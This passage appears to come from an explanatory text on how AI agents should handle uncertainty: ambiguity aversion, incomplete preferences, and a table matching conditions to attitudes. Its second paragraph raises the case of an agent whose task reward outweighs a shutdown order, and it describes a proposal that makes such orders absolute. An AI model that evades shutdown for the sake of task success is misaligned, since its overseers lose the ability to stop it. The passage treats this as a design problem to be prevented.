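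A robot doesn't need to be ambiguity-averse to see a benefit in asking. It would see none if it relied on a single best guess, but an ambiguity-neutral Bayesian already takes the possible benefit into account. Incomplete preferences don't require ambiguity aversion either, since an agent can let people answer that two options are incomparable without choosing by the worst case.

Benavoli and colleagues also want some instructions to have absolute priority. With ordinary utilities, a large enough reward for finishing a task can outweigh an order to shut down. Under their proposal, once a person gives that order, no amount of success at the task can make up for evading it. This is a claim about values, and it needs care under uncertainty because, if no action is certain to comply, the slightest difference in the chance of compliance would override everything else.

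### Conditions that favor each attitude

Several of these conditions usually hold at once, and an agent may need different attitudes to different unknowns in the same decision. For example, a trading agent could assume the worst about a counterparty's private information while averaging over the possibilities for next month's weather.

| Condition | Attitude it favors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes are cheap and reversible, and many choices remain | Neutral, with a temporary bonus for uncertain options | The agent can use what it learns |
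| The agent can't learn from its choice, but evidence supports a prior | Neutral | Nothing is gained by exploring, and the average has a justification |
| Mistakes are permanent, and evidence supports a probability for them | Neutral, with the full harm in the utility function | The stakes already produce the caution |
| Mistakes are permanent, no probability is defensible, and a safe default exists | Averse | Nobody can justify the gamble to the people at risk, and refusing it costs them little |
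| An adversary can study the agent's policy | Averse about whatever the adversary controls | The adversary will look for the worst case |
| No safe default exists | Neutral or robust, with a request for help if possible | Worst cases may tie or depend on remote disasters |
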